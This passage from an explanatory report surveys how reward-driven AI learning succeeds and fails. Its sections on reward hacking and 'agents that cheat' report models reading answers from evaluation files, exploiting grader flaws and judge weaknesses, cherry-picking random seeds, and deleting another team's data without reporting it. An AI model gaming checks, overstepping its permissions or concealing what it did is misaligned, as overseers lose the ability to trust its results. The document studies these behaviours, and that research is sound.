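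- **The training may have been too short.** Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model was weak, such as unfamiliar logic puzzles.
- **Old skills can combine into new ones.** Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model some made-up operations on text, then rewarded it for applying two in a row correctly. It learned to handle longer chains as well, which imitation of correct answers did not achieve.

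In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random rather than for correct answers. Its score on a standard test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Because the random rewards contained no information about mathematics, the training must have brought out habits the Qwen model already had. A gain on Qwen models alone is therefore weak evidence that a model learned anything from its rewards.

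Reward training can evidently add abilities when the tasks are new to the model and training is long enough. On familiar competition problems, much of the benefit is greater reliability. This matters a great deal to someone who wants one answer and cannot check it, but less when a verifier can check a thousand attempts.

### Code evolution against repeated sampling

AlphaEvolve and similar systems do not retrain the language model, so the question for them is whether the elaborate search loop around the model helps. In Google DeepMind's own tests on two problems, AlphaEvolve did worse when the developers removed the evolutionary part and gave the model the same starting program every time.

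Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, reached a less favourable conclusion about such systems in general. One of their baselines asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best. Another showed the model some of its earlier attempts. These baselines matched or beat more sophisticated methods at improving mathematical bounds, designing AI agents and competing in machine learning competitions. For the mathematical problems, performance depended mostly on how an expert had set up the search space and on the subject knowledge in the prompt, and less on the choice of evolutionary method.

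### Which gains survive

The case for crediting learning is weakest where a computer can generate and check billions of candidates. Random walks, annealing and enumeration can eventually match the learned system's results there, as they did for multiplying small matrices and for short sorting routines. Even in these cases, the learned system sometimes found the result first, and AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication algorithm changed what mathematicians thought was worth looking for.

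The case for crediting reward-driven learning is stronger for controllers than for discovery systems, because controllers cannot try a billion alternatives before acting. The balloon experiment is the best evidence, because the learned policy beat Loon's own well-tuned algorithm. Swift's advantage over conventional drone controllers is harder to interpret, because only Swift had data from the real track.

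Expert design contributed heavily to both approaches. Mathematicians had expressed matrix multiplication as a problem about tensors long before AlphaTensor turned it into a game, and people also invented the flips used in flip-graph search. The neutrino search also relied on rules for excluding theories that were bound to fail, and the TCV tokamak controller relied on physicists' knowledge of where their simulator was wrong.

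## What did the solved tasks have in common?

Experts also chose which problems to try, and several researchers have described what they think makes a problem suitable. Most looked for features that the successes shared, but one group started with the obstacles and measured how much each one hurt performance.

### Published criteria

In the Nobel lecture *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave three conditions for a suitable problem:

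- a vast number of combinations to search
- a clear objective to measure solutions against
- plentiful data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both

Go meets all three conditions. It has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, the rules determine who won, and a program can play against itself as often as needed. But Hassabis's main example was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and learned from about 170,000 known structures, not from trial and error. The conditions therefore describe AI-guided search in general. A vast number of combinations is a reason to use learning, though it doesn't make a problem easier. When the search space is small enough, as it is for the shortest sorting routines, a computer can try everything.

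The AI researcher Jason Wei focuses almost entirely on the objective. In a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei argues that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI on it. Ideally, everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only accepting or rejecting them. Fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon meets all these conditions. Designing a new diet meets almost none, since anyone can propose a diet in a sentence but it takes years to find out whether it benefits people.

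Wei predicted that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem that has all five properties. The Lean proofs of autumn 2026 broadly fit this prediction, although Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so these tasks lack the last property. However, the law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so its defenders can always explain a failure by saying the task was impossible. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But Wei also points out that benchmarks that are hard to verify are unlikely to become popular, so this evidence includes few of the cases that could count against the law.

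Another researcher, Andrej Karpathy, describes suitability in terms of practice. He says that an environment must allow new attempts, allow many of them, and provide a reward (quoted in Willison, 2025).

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) based their criteria on their own attempts to improve computer systems with OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve produced one program that rebalanced work between graphics processors five times as fast as the best earlier method. Most of the case studies took a few hours and cost no more than tens of dollars.

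| What helps | Suitable example | Unsuitable example |
|---|---|---|
| The change affects one small part of the system | A scheduler or a load balancer | A protocol that keeps many machines in agreement |
| The evaluation is reliable | Checking that every request reaches a working copy of the service | Proving that an arbitrarily rewritten database query gives the same answer, which is impossible in general |
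| The evaluation is fast and cheap | A run in a simple simulator | Compressing a neural network, at over 12 hours per cycle |

Evaluation speed matters a great deal because a search may need to test a thousand candidates. Tested one after another, they would take 500 days at 12 hours each but less than three hours at ten seconds each. Cheng and colleagues also expect little benefit where a conventional solver can already handle the problem. Their preference for small changes partly reflects the language models of 2025. A year later, the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines, so size is evidently less of a barrier when a verifier can check the whole result.

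Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, add a condition that matters more for controllers. They find that in successful applications the learner could usually practise extensively, in the real environment or a faithful simulator, and the environment then changed so little that the finished policy rarely needed retraining. Their example is a policy that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It trained against a varied population of opponents and raced without further learning. Opponents behaved differently from race to race, but the controls, physics and reward stayed the same.

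Gran Turismo is an easy case, because the game is a simulator and the policy never had to drive a real car. Hassabis and Wei do not list stable conditions, probably because the rules of Go and the truth of a theorem never change.

### Adding obstacles to simulated tasks

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, started from the opposite end, with nine obstacles that real systems often present:

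- few trials on the live system
- delays in sensing, acting or receiving rewards
- many state and action variables
- safety limits that the policy must rarely or never break
- conditions that the learner cannot fully observe, or that change
- several objectives at once, or a poorly specified reward
- very little time to choose each action
- only recorded data to learn from
- operators who need to understand the policy's decisions

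The researchers took simulated control tasks that existing methods could learn and added obstacles one at a time to measure how much each lowered the score. They delayed signals, added random noise, made sensors stick or drop out, and changed the physics. Because the rest of the task stayed the same, they could attribute a lower score to the added obstacle, which isn't possible when comparing different successful projects.

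Even a short delay can make control much worse. If observations arrive three steps late and commands take another three steps to act, the policy is choosing an action for a moment six steps after the one it can observe. A walking robot may already be falling by then. To choose well, the policy needs a record of its recent commands and has to predict their effect on the robot.

In the preprint *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that scores fell as delays, noise and sensor faults got worse. Adding irrelevant variables to the observations did little harm. The preprint presents most of the single-obstacle losses as graphs, and its clearest figures come from tests with several obstacles at once. In the version labelled "easy", one learner's score for making a simulated humanoid walk fell from 934 to 103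 out of a possible 1,000, a loss of 89%.

Another standard learner, DMPO, scored 464 on balancing a pole on a cart, 474 on a two-legged walker and 568 on a four-legged robot in the same easy version, but only 1.3 on the humanoid. These scores appear in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021), which tested a form of MuZero on the combined obstacles. This form had a memory to help with missing information, and it clearly beat the earlier methods at all three difficulty levels, with three runs per experiment. Some of the loss was therefore due to the learners rather than the tasks. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of planning.

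The finding about irrelevant variables has not held up everywhere. In *HumanoidBench* (2024), learners needed a large number of steps even to make a simulated humanoid with dexterous hands walk. The researchers attribute this to the many extra state and action variables, because the algorithms failed to ignore the hands even though walking barely uses them. Extra actions are probably worse than extra observations, because the learner has to try the actions to find out that they don't matter.

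### Irpan's complaints, eight years on

In 2018, Alex Irpan, then working on robotics at Google, published the field's best-known critique, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. When people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, Irpan said no, and thought this was the right answer at least 70% of the time. The essay also lists properties that make success more likely: almost unlimited experience, a simplified version of the problem, self-play, a clear reward that the learner cannot exploit, and frequent feedback. Irpan considered none of them strictly necessary.

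Two of the complaints no longer hold. Irpan could find only two practical uses, both at Google. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that reward training with verifiers became a major stage in building language models in 2025. Irpan also pointed out that Boston Dynamics' walking robots relied on classical control. By 2023, *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* had reported that a full-sized humanoid could walk in the real world with a policy trained in thousands of randomised simulations and no further tuning. Interconnects' *Pretraining quadrupeds* describes similar work on four-legged robots as a combination of learning and engineering. In one project, a neural network made the simulator more accurate by learning to imitate the robot's actuators, which are difficult to model by hand.

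Researchers have partly met two others:

- **Learning takes too much experience.** The best Atari learner in Irpan's essay needed 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to reach the human level on the median game. Most people pick up such a game in minutes. Robot arms have since learned precise tasks in one to two and a half hours, but they started with human demonstrations. DreamerV3, which had none, needed up to 100 million steps to find a diamond in Minecraft.
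- **Results depend on luck.** When Irpan trained a program to balance a pendulum ten times, with only the random starting numbers changed, three of the runs failed. DreamerV3 found a diamond in all ten of its runs and used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. Few other methods have passed such a broad test.

The complaint about narrow policies still applies to most controllers. Each drone policy described earlier learned one track, and AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. Language models can handle many kinds of problem, but much of this breadth comes from the text they learned from before any reward training. Simpler methods still work better on some problems, such as multiplying small matrices, and designing a reward still takes a lot of work.

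In 2020, two years after Irpan's essay, Chen Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new algorithms had tackled most of these problems. That was optimistic at the time. Much of the later progress came from faster simulation and from models that had already learned a great deal before reward training began. Irpan had suggested both approaches, including using reinforcement learning only as a final stage of training.

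### Nine tasks and six features

These accounts suggest six features to compare. A score is *exact* if a computer measures the goal itself instead of estimating it. Trials are *plentiful* if the system can make many thousands of them, and restarts are *safe* if a failure does no damage and the next attempt starts afresh. A model is *accurate* if it reliably predicts the effects of actions. Feedback is *graded* if it distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Conditions are *stable* if the finished system operates under the same conditions it trained in. "Simulated" means that the feature existed only inside a simulator or a learned model.

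| Task | Exact score | Cheap trials | Free restarts | Accurate model | Graded feedback | Stable conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go (AlphaZero) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Matrix multiplication (AlphaTensor) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proofs in Lean (AlphaProof) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plasma shape (TCV) | Partly | Simulated | Simulated | Partly | Yes | Partly |
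| Drone racing (Swift) | Partly | Simulated | Simulated | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Balloon navigation (Loon) | Yes | Simulated | Simulated | No | Yes | No |
| Cooling plants (DeepMind and Trane) | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Minecraft from recordings (Dreamer 4) | No | Simulated | Simulated | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Fitting parts with a robot arm (HIL-SERL) | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |

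No column has "Yes" in every row, so none of the six is necessary in its full form. But every task had a score that a computer could produce without a person judging each attempt, and this seems necessary. For the robot arm and Minecraft, the score was a neural network's estimate, which a policy can learn to exploit. Both projects limited this risk. The robot arm project used human supervision, and the Minecraft project penalised the policy for straying far from human play.

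The most common tradeoff is that a system with a good model needs fewer real trials. The plasma and drone policies learned in simulators, where trials are easy to run and can be restarted at will. A system with neither a simulator nor easy real trials needs another source of knowledge. The robot arm had human demonstrations and corrections, and the cooling controller had the plant's operating records.

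A system can also learn without graded feedback if it succeeds often enough. In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so wins are never rare. AlphaProof practised on millions of problems, many of them easy enough to solve, and the robot arm began with successful examples.

#### Balloons and Minecraft

Balloon navigation lacked two features that seem important for a controller. The winds kept changing, and no available model predicted them accurately. The policy coped partly because it had trained on randomly varied winds, so each day's wind was new to it but fell within a familiar range. This is a weaker kind of stability than the table's definition, close to what Gazi and colleagues describe in Gran Turismo. The task also left time to correct mistakes. A balloon can usually recover after drifting the wrong way for three minutes, whereas a plasma may be lost within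 milliseconds.

Success may also depend on the balloon. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites simulations in which controllers kept simpler balloons within 50 kilometres of their target for only 25% and 12.5% of the flight. One of these balloons could change height only by releasing gas or dropping ballast. The paper also cites simulations in which success varied greatly with the season and region.

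Dreamer 4 is a weaker exception. It learned from recorded play instead of trials in the real game, and it made an iron pickaxe far more often than it found a diamond. Recordings can evidently replace trials for tasks that people often complete in them, but there is only weak evidence that they can do so for a long sequence that people rarely complete.

#### When all six features are present

Having all six features does not guarantee success. AlphaTensor's search for ways to multiply 3×3 matrices had all six, but it could not beat the existing record, and no better method existed modulo 2.

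HumanoidBench is more informative, because its tasks were possible. The learners had a computed reward, trained in the same simulator they were tested in, and could restart freely, yet they still struggled to walk. But their trials were relatively slow. DreamerV3 took about 48 hours to run 10 million steps on this benchmark, while Swift ran 100 million in 50 minutes, a rate almost 600 times as high. Whether trials are fast enough is a matter of degree, and a more complicated body needs more of them.

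### The missing failures

All nine tasks are in the table because something worked. To find out whether a feature helps, we also need to know how often projects with that feature fail. Suppose researchers try 900 problems with a good simulator and 100 without one, and one in ten succeeds in each group. Then 90 of the 100 successes will have had a simulator, even though it made no difference to the chance of success.

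Few researchers would start a project without a score or a means of practising. Researchers also publish selectively, so nobody knows how many teams had an accurate simulator and a sensible reward and still gave up. Irpan observed that it is easier to write a story around a positive result than a negative one, although researchers get negative results far more often.

*Barbarians at the Gate* is a partial exception. It used a language model to classify failures in 420 records of OpenEvolve's searches. Some programs did not run or exceeded their budget, some searches got stuck on one idea, and some finished programs ignored a constraint or exploited a loophole in the evaluation. But these failures came from projects the researchers had already judged suitable, so we can learn little from them about other problems.

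The features also tend to occur together. A problem that exists entirely in software usually has an exact score, cheap trials, free restarts and an accurate model. The first three rows of the table differ only in graded feedback, so comparing them cannot show which of the other five features mattered. Physical machines tend to lack several features at once, so it is just as hard to tell which missing feature mattered.

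Experiments like those of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues largely avoid both problems, because they change one feature of a fixed task and report how much performance drops. Few such experiments exist so far, and they use simulated tasks. In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) found that benchmarks still often leave out changing conditions and missing information. On their own more realistic simulated tasks, standard learners were competitive with rule-based controllers.

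## What goes wrong when the score is not the goal?

A computer could produce a score for all nine of those tasks, but in several the score only estimated what people wanted. A program that maximises an estimate tends to find the cases where the estimate is too high. This is the idea behind *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

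### Choosing by an imperfect score

Suppose a program generates many candidate solutions and keeps the one with the highest score, where

score = true quality + error

Suppose a score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 1,000 scores is on average about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

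Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a score is real. When quality and error both average zero, it reduces to

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The two variances are equal here, so only half of the winner's score, about 2.3, is quality. The other half is error.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Gap |
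|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Searching harder widens the gap between score and quality. It still pays, because the quality keeps rising too.

That changes if extreme errors are more common than in a bell curve. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. One candidate in 1,000 then has an error above 10, while only one in 3.5 million has a quality above 5. A very high score is therefore almost certainly due to error. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's error is typically around 11 and its expected quality only about 0.4. With a million, the error is typically around 110 and the expected quality about 0.04, hardly better than that of a random candidate.

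*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that selecting candidates for a high score can fail to select for quality. The paper treats the score as the sum of quality and an independent error. If the error has a much heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of candidates scoring above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, their expected quality grows without limit.

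In the heavy-tailed example, extreme optimisation is useless but not harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. They call the law strong when over-optimising worsens results on the true goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example of the strong form, in which large errors tend to occur where quality is low. This can happen in practice when effort spent on fooling a test takes effort away from the task.

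Scoring errors matter only if they favour some candidates over others. If every score is 10 points too high, the ranking and the winner stay the same, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designer did not want. In the classic case, from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It did not finish the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

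The game's score measured something other than racing, though it had no random error. The early tokamak reward that led a policy to make the plasma rounder also measured something other than what its designers wanted. In both cases the designers could see the problem and had an obvious correction, such as a reward for finishing the race. Correcting a reward is much harder when nobody can write down a formula for the goal.

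### Learned reward models

Advice and essays have no exact score. Developers therefore often train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is usually

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is about 73%. The language model is then trained to get high scores from the reward model, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

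Gao and colleagues measured what happens when this training goes too far. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller models, the *proxy*, and checked the results with the large one, which they called the *gold* model.

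The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with the simpler method of generating n answers and keeping the best. For the simpler method, the gold score closely followed

R = d · (α − β·d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

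If the proxy's errors had been just independent, bell-shaped noise, the gold score would have kept rising, so its fall rules that out. Heavy-tailed errors could explain the fall, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails when they sampled the scores of two openly available reward models. They think a reward model's errors probably depend on the quality of the answer. It therefore seems more likely that a reward model overrates certain kinds of answer and training leads the model to produce them.

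Larger proxy models and more comparison data gave better gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the original language model, which developers commonly use to prevent over-optimisation, worked no better than stopping training early. But the gold model was itself a neural network, so the experiment measured agreement between two models rather than people's opinions.

Even a reward model that perfectly predicted human approval would sometimes reward wrong answers, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that human raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model excessively flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users'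 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

### Grading with rubrics

By 2026, a common alternative was to write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question, and have a second language model judge which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for clear language. An answer that leaves out only the warning signs earns 7/10, or 0.7.

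Rubrics make the standard explicit, but a policy can still exploit them. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, using a cheap judge for the reward. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, which cost 20 times as much, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose for the first 240 steps, so the answers were probably improving. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the cheap judge's score kept climbing to 72%.

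The stronger judge can also be wrong, but if one judge simply gave scores that were higher by a fixed amount, the two curves would rise and fall together. The model's answers also became more uniform and template-like late in training. For example, a model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary may satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" regardless of what the summary contains.

Yang and colleagues tried removing a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single trick would always earn a reward. The table gives the stronger judge's scores.

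| Questions | Criteria removed | Best score in training | Average over the last 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The repair slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On the science questions, stopping the ordinary training at its best point would have given a better model than training to the end with the repair. But to know when to stop, a developer needs a better judge than the one supplying the reward.

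Other studies have found faults in both the judges and the rubrics:

- **Judges give credit for missing content.** *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a judge that gave high marks on some criteria even when the required information was completely absent. The training reward rose while the answers met less of the rubric.
- **Rubrics leave things out.** In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), stronger judges greatly reduced the exploitation of judging errors. But when the rubric did not mention important faults, judges using it preferred the trained model, while judges who assessed the answers as a whole preferred the original one.

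*STAR-GRPO* (2026) reports a method that varies how much training relies on the rubric score. The method raised an independent judge's score from 0.27 to 0.32, but narrowed the gap between the rubric score and the judge's score by only 21%. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes fixing faulty rubrics before training. Rubrics can evidently improve open-ended answers for a while, but neither method makes it safe to keep maximising the score.

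### Agents that cheat

In coding tasks, an agent that can run commands and edit files may be able to access the tests, the answers or the scoring program. Its score may therefore be unreliable, even though software tests don't depend on anyone's opinion.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles. The models appeared to solve 41.5% of them but did so honestly in only 26.1% of cases. In the rest, they found published solutions online or read the answer from the evaluation's own files. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and four cheated more.

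Instructions helped less in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Seven agents cheated at rates from 20.8% to 76.1%, and a warning to produce valid results reduced the rate by only about 6 percentage points. Ignorance of the rules does not explain all of this behaviour. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a forbidden action and then carried it out anyway.

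In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing its own comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and did not report it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Low rates are achievable, but the tracker does not show which training methods produced them.

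Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where the highest rate for any model was 13.9%. Its successor, Opus 4.6, had the highest rate in *BAITBENCH*, at 76.1%. The two tests offered different opportunities to cheat, so neither result is a general cheating rate for these models.

Agents that work together can copy one another's cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. The share rose to 94% among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

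These studies test finished models, so they don't prove that reward training caused the cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) suggests how it could. The researchers were looking for training problems that models solve only some of the time, and found that leading models often obtained the answers to these problems without working them out. If training rewards such an attempt, the model becomes more likely to cheat again.

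### Flaws in the evaluators of discovery systems

A discovery system may test thousands of candidates, so it is likely to find any weakness in its evaluator. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote code for graphics processors and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outsiders soon found that some of the code did not work properly. The company acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation program, which let some code skip the correctness check.

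Terence Tao and three colleagues encountered subtler loopholes when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025. For example, a condition may have to hold at every point in a range, but the evaluator tests only a grid of points. A search can then find a function that meets the condition at the tested points and breaks it between them.

Research agents can also take advantage of chance. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), agents based on GPT models rarely broke the rules, but in three of the four cases they repeated the same training recipe with different random starting numbers and kept the best result. If chance alone shifts a score by about 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the average. Agents based on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 broke the rules more often, usually by reading which test questions their model had failed and writing training examples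 to cover them.

The best fix for discovery systems is a second, stricter check, like the full test at the end of Truter's search for Fano varieties or the separate verifier in the quantum-circuit project. Such checks are practical because a discovery system only has to produce a few good results, whereas a model that gives advice to millions of people needs to be right each time, and nobody can check every answer.

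### Why Go and formal proof mostly escape

In Go, the rules determine who won, so the score of a finished game contains no error. AlphaZero's value network makes errors, but training keeps correcting it with the results of finished games. Lean checks proofs just as exactly. More search produces stronger play or more proofs without widening any gap between the score and the goal.

Even in Go, where the score is exact, a program trained by self-play can have weaknesses because it learns to beat opponents like itself. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman program based on AlphaZero's method. An improved version won more than 97% of its games by getting KataGo to misjudge large circular groups of stones, which had seldom come up in its training. People were able to learn the same strategy.

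Formal proof can fail differently, because the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers. Someone who writes a − b = 0 to mean "a equals b" therefore also includes every case where a is smaller than b. A translator may also write conditions that no number can meet, such as n > 3 and n < 2. Any claim about such numbers is then automatically true, and a system searching for proofs may find a trivial proof.

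Mistranslated problems do little harm in training, where AlphaProof could still learn from them, but a mistranslation matters a great deal when someone announces a result. The experts who reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof found that its first theorem was too weak. The Riemann proof avoided this problem by using a statement the Lean community had already examined.

### Is solving problems the goal of mathematics?

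A correct proof of the right statement may still fall short of what mathematicians want. On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration in which they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Tao (2026), one of the signers, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

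The argument is an example of Goodhart's law. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians would then study, simplify and teach. If AI companies produce proofs faster than people can absorb them, a solved problem no longer indicates that anyone understands more. The signers also object that rushed announcements fail to credit earlier work, and they worry that students will lose problems on which to develop their skills. They accept that AI could speed up genuine study.

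Thousands of others signed the Fields medallists' letter, but several mathematicians disagreed with parts of its argument. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, argues that mathematicians lie on a spectrum from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. Gowers does not want to call either attitude wrong. For the second group, a solved problem is much closer to the goal.

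In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already use theorems they have not fully understood, so verified machine proofs add to their tools. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the purpose of mathematics, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded the number of results. On this view, mathematicians had adopted the wrong measure themselves, and AI made the consequences harder to ignore.

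The results of autumn 2026 partly support both sides. Mathematicians do not yet understand the Riemann proof, as the declaration's signers feared. But Doğan and colleagues soon simplified OpenAI's argument about matrix multiplication, so a machine's proof can also lead to human understanding. That simplification required people who wanted to do the work, and the declaration's strongest point may be that proofs are now arriving faster than such people can deal with them.

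In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have traditionally earned. This would reward something closer to understanding. But no program can check an explanation as Lean checks a proof, so training an AI system to write explanations would require a reward model or a rubric, with the weaknesses both have shown in scoring essays and advice.

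## Which goals cannot be written as a sum of rewards?

Nobody can write an exact formula for a good explanation. Other goals are easy to state exactly but hard to express as a sum of rewards to maximise.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that a suitable reward exists for every goal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh et al., 2021), which Sutton wrote with three colleagues at DeepMind, makes the bolder claim that intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception and language, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward.

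"Reward is Enough" argues that maximising a simple reward in a complicated world requires many abilities. A squirrel that only minimises hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the hiding places. The choice of reward may hardly matter, since a system rewarded for collecting round pebbles might also have to understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a pebble-collecting company. The paper's main evidence is AlphaZero, which developed its own openings and tactics from the results of its games alone. The paper conjectures that a powerful trial-and-error learner in a rich enough environment would develop general intelligence, but gives no guarantee of how much experience it would need.

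The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, and researchers have used mathematics to answer much of that question. It is separate from the hypothesis in *Reward is enough*, which is about the abilities that result from pursuing a reward.

### Two forks

Suppose a robot sets two places at a table, one after the other. Each fork can go on the left or the right, as long as the two places match. The state includes only which place the robot is setting. Let the rewards be a for left and b for right at the first place, and c for left and d for right at the second, with any discount already included.

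| First fork | Second fork | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | a + c |
| Right | Right | Yes | b + d |
| Left | Right | No | a + d |
| Right | Left | No | b + c |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. Because the sums are equal, no choice of the four numbers can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

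*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses an equivalent example, in which the acceptable policies take a different action in each of two states. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the latest step. The researchers considered tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events, and proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Another such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the learner's position.

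They also found an efficient algorithm that, for a known environment, either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They tested it on tasks defined by randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of such tasks was higher when the acceptable policies differed more. The problem therefore extends beyond contrived examples, but randomly chosen tasks are weak evidence of how often it affects goals that people have.

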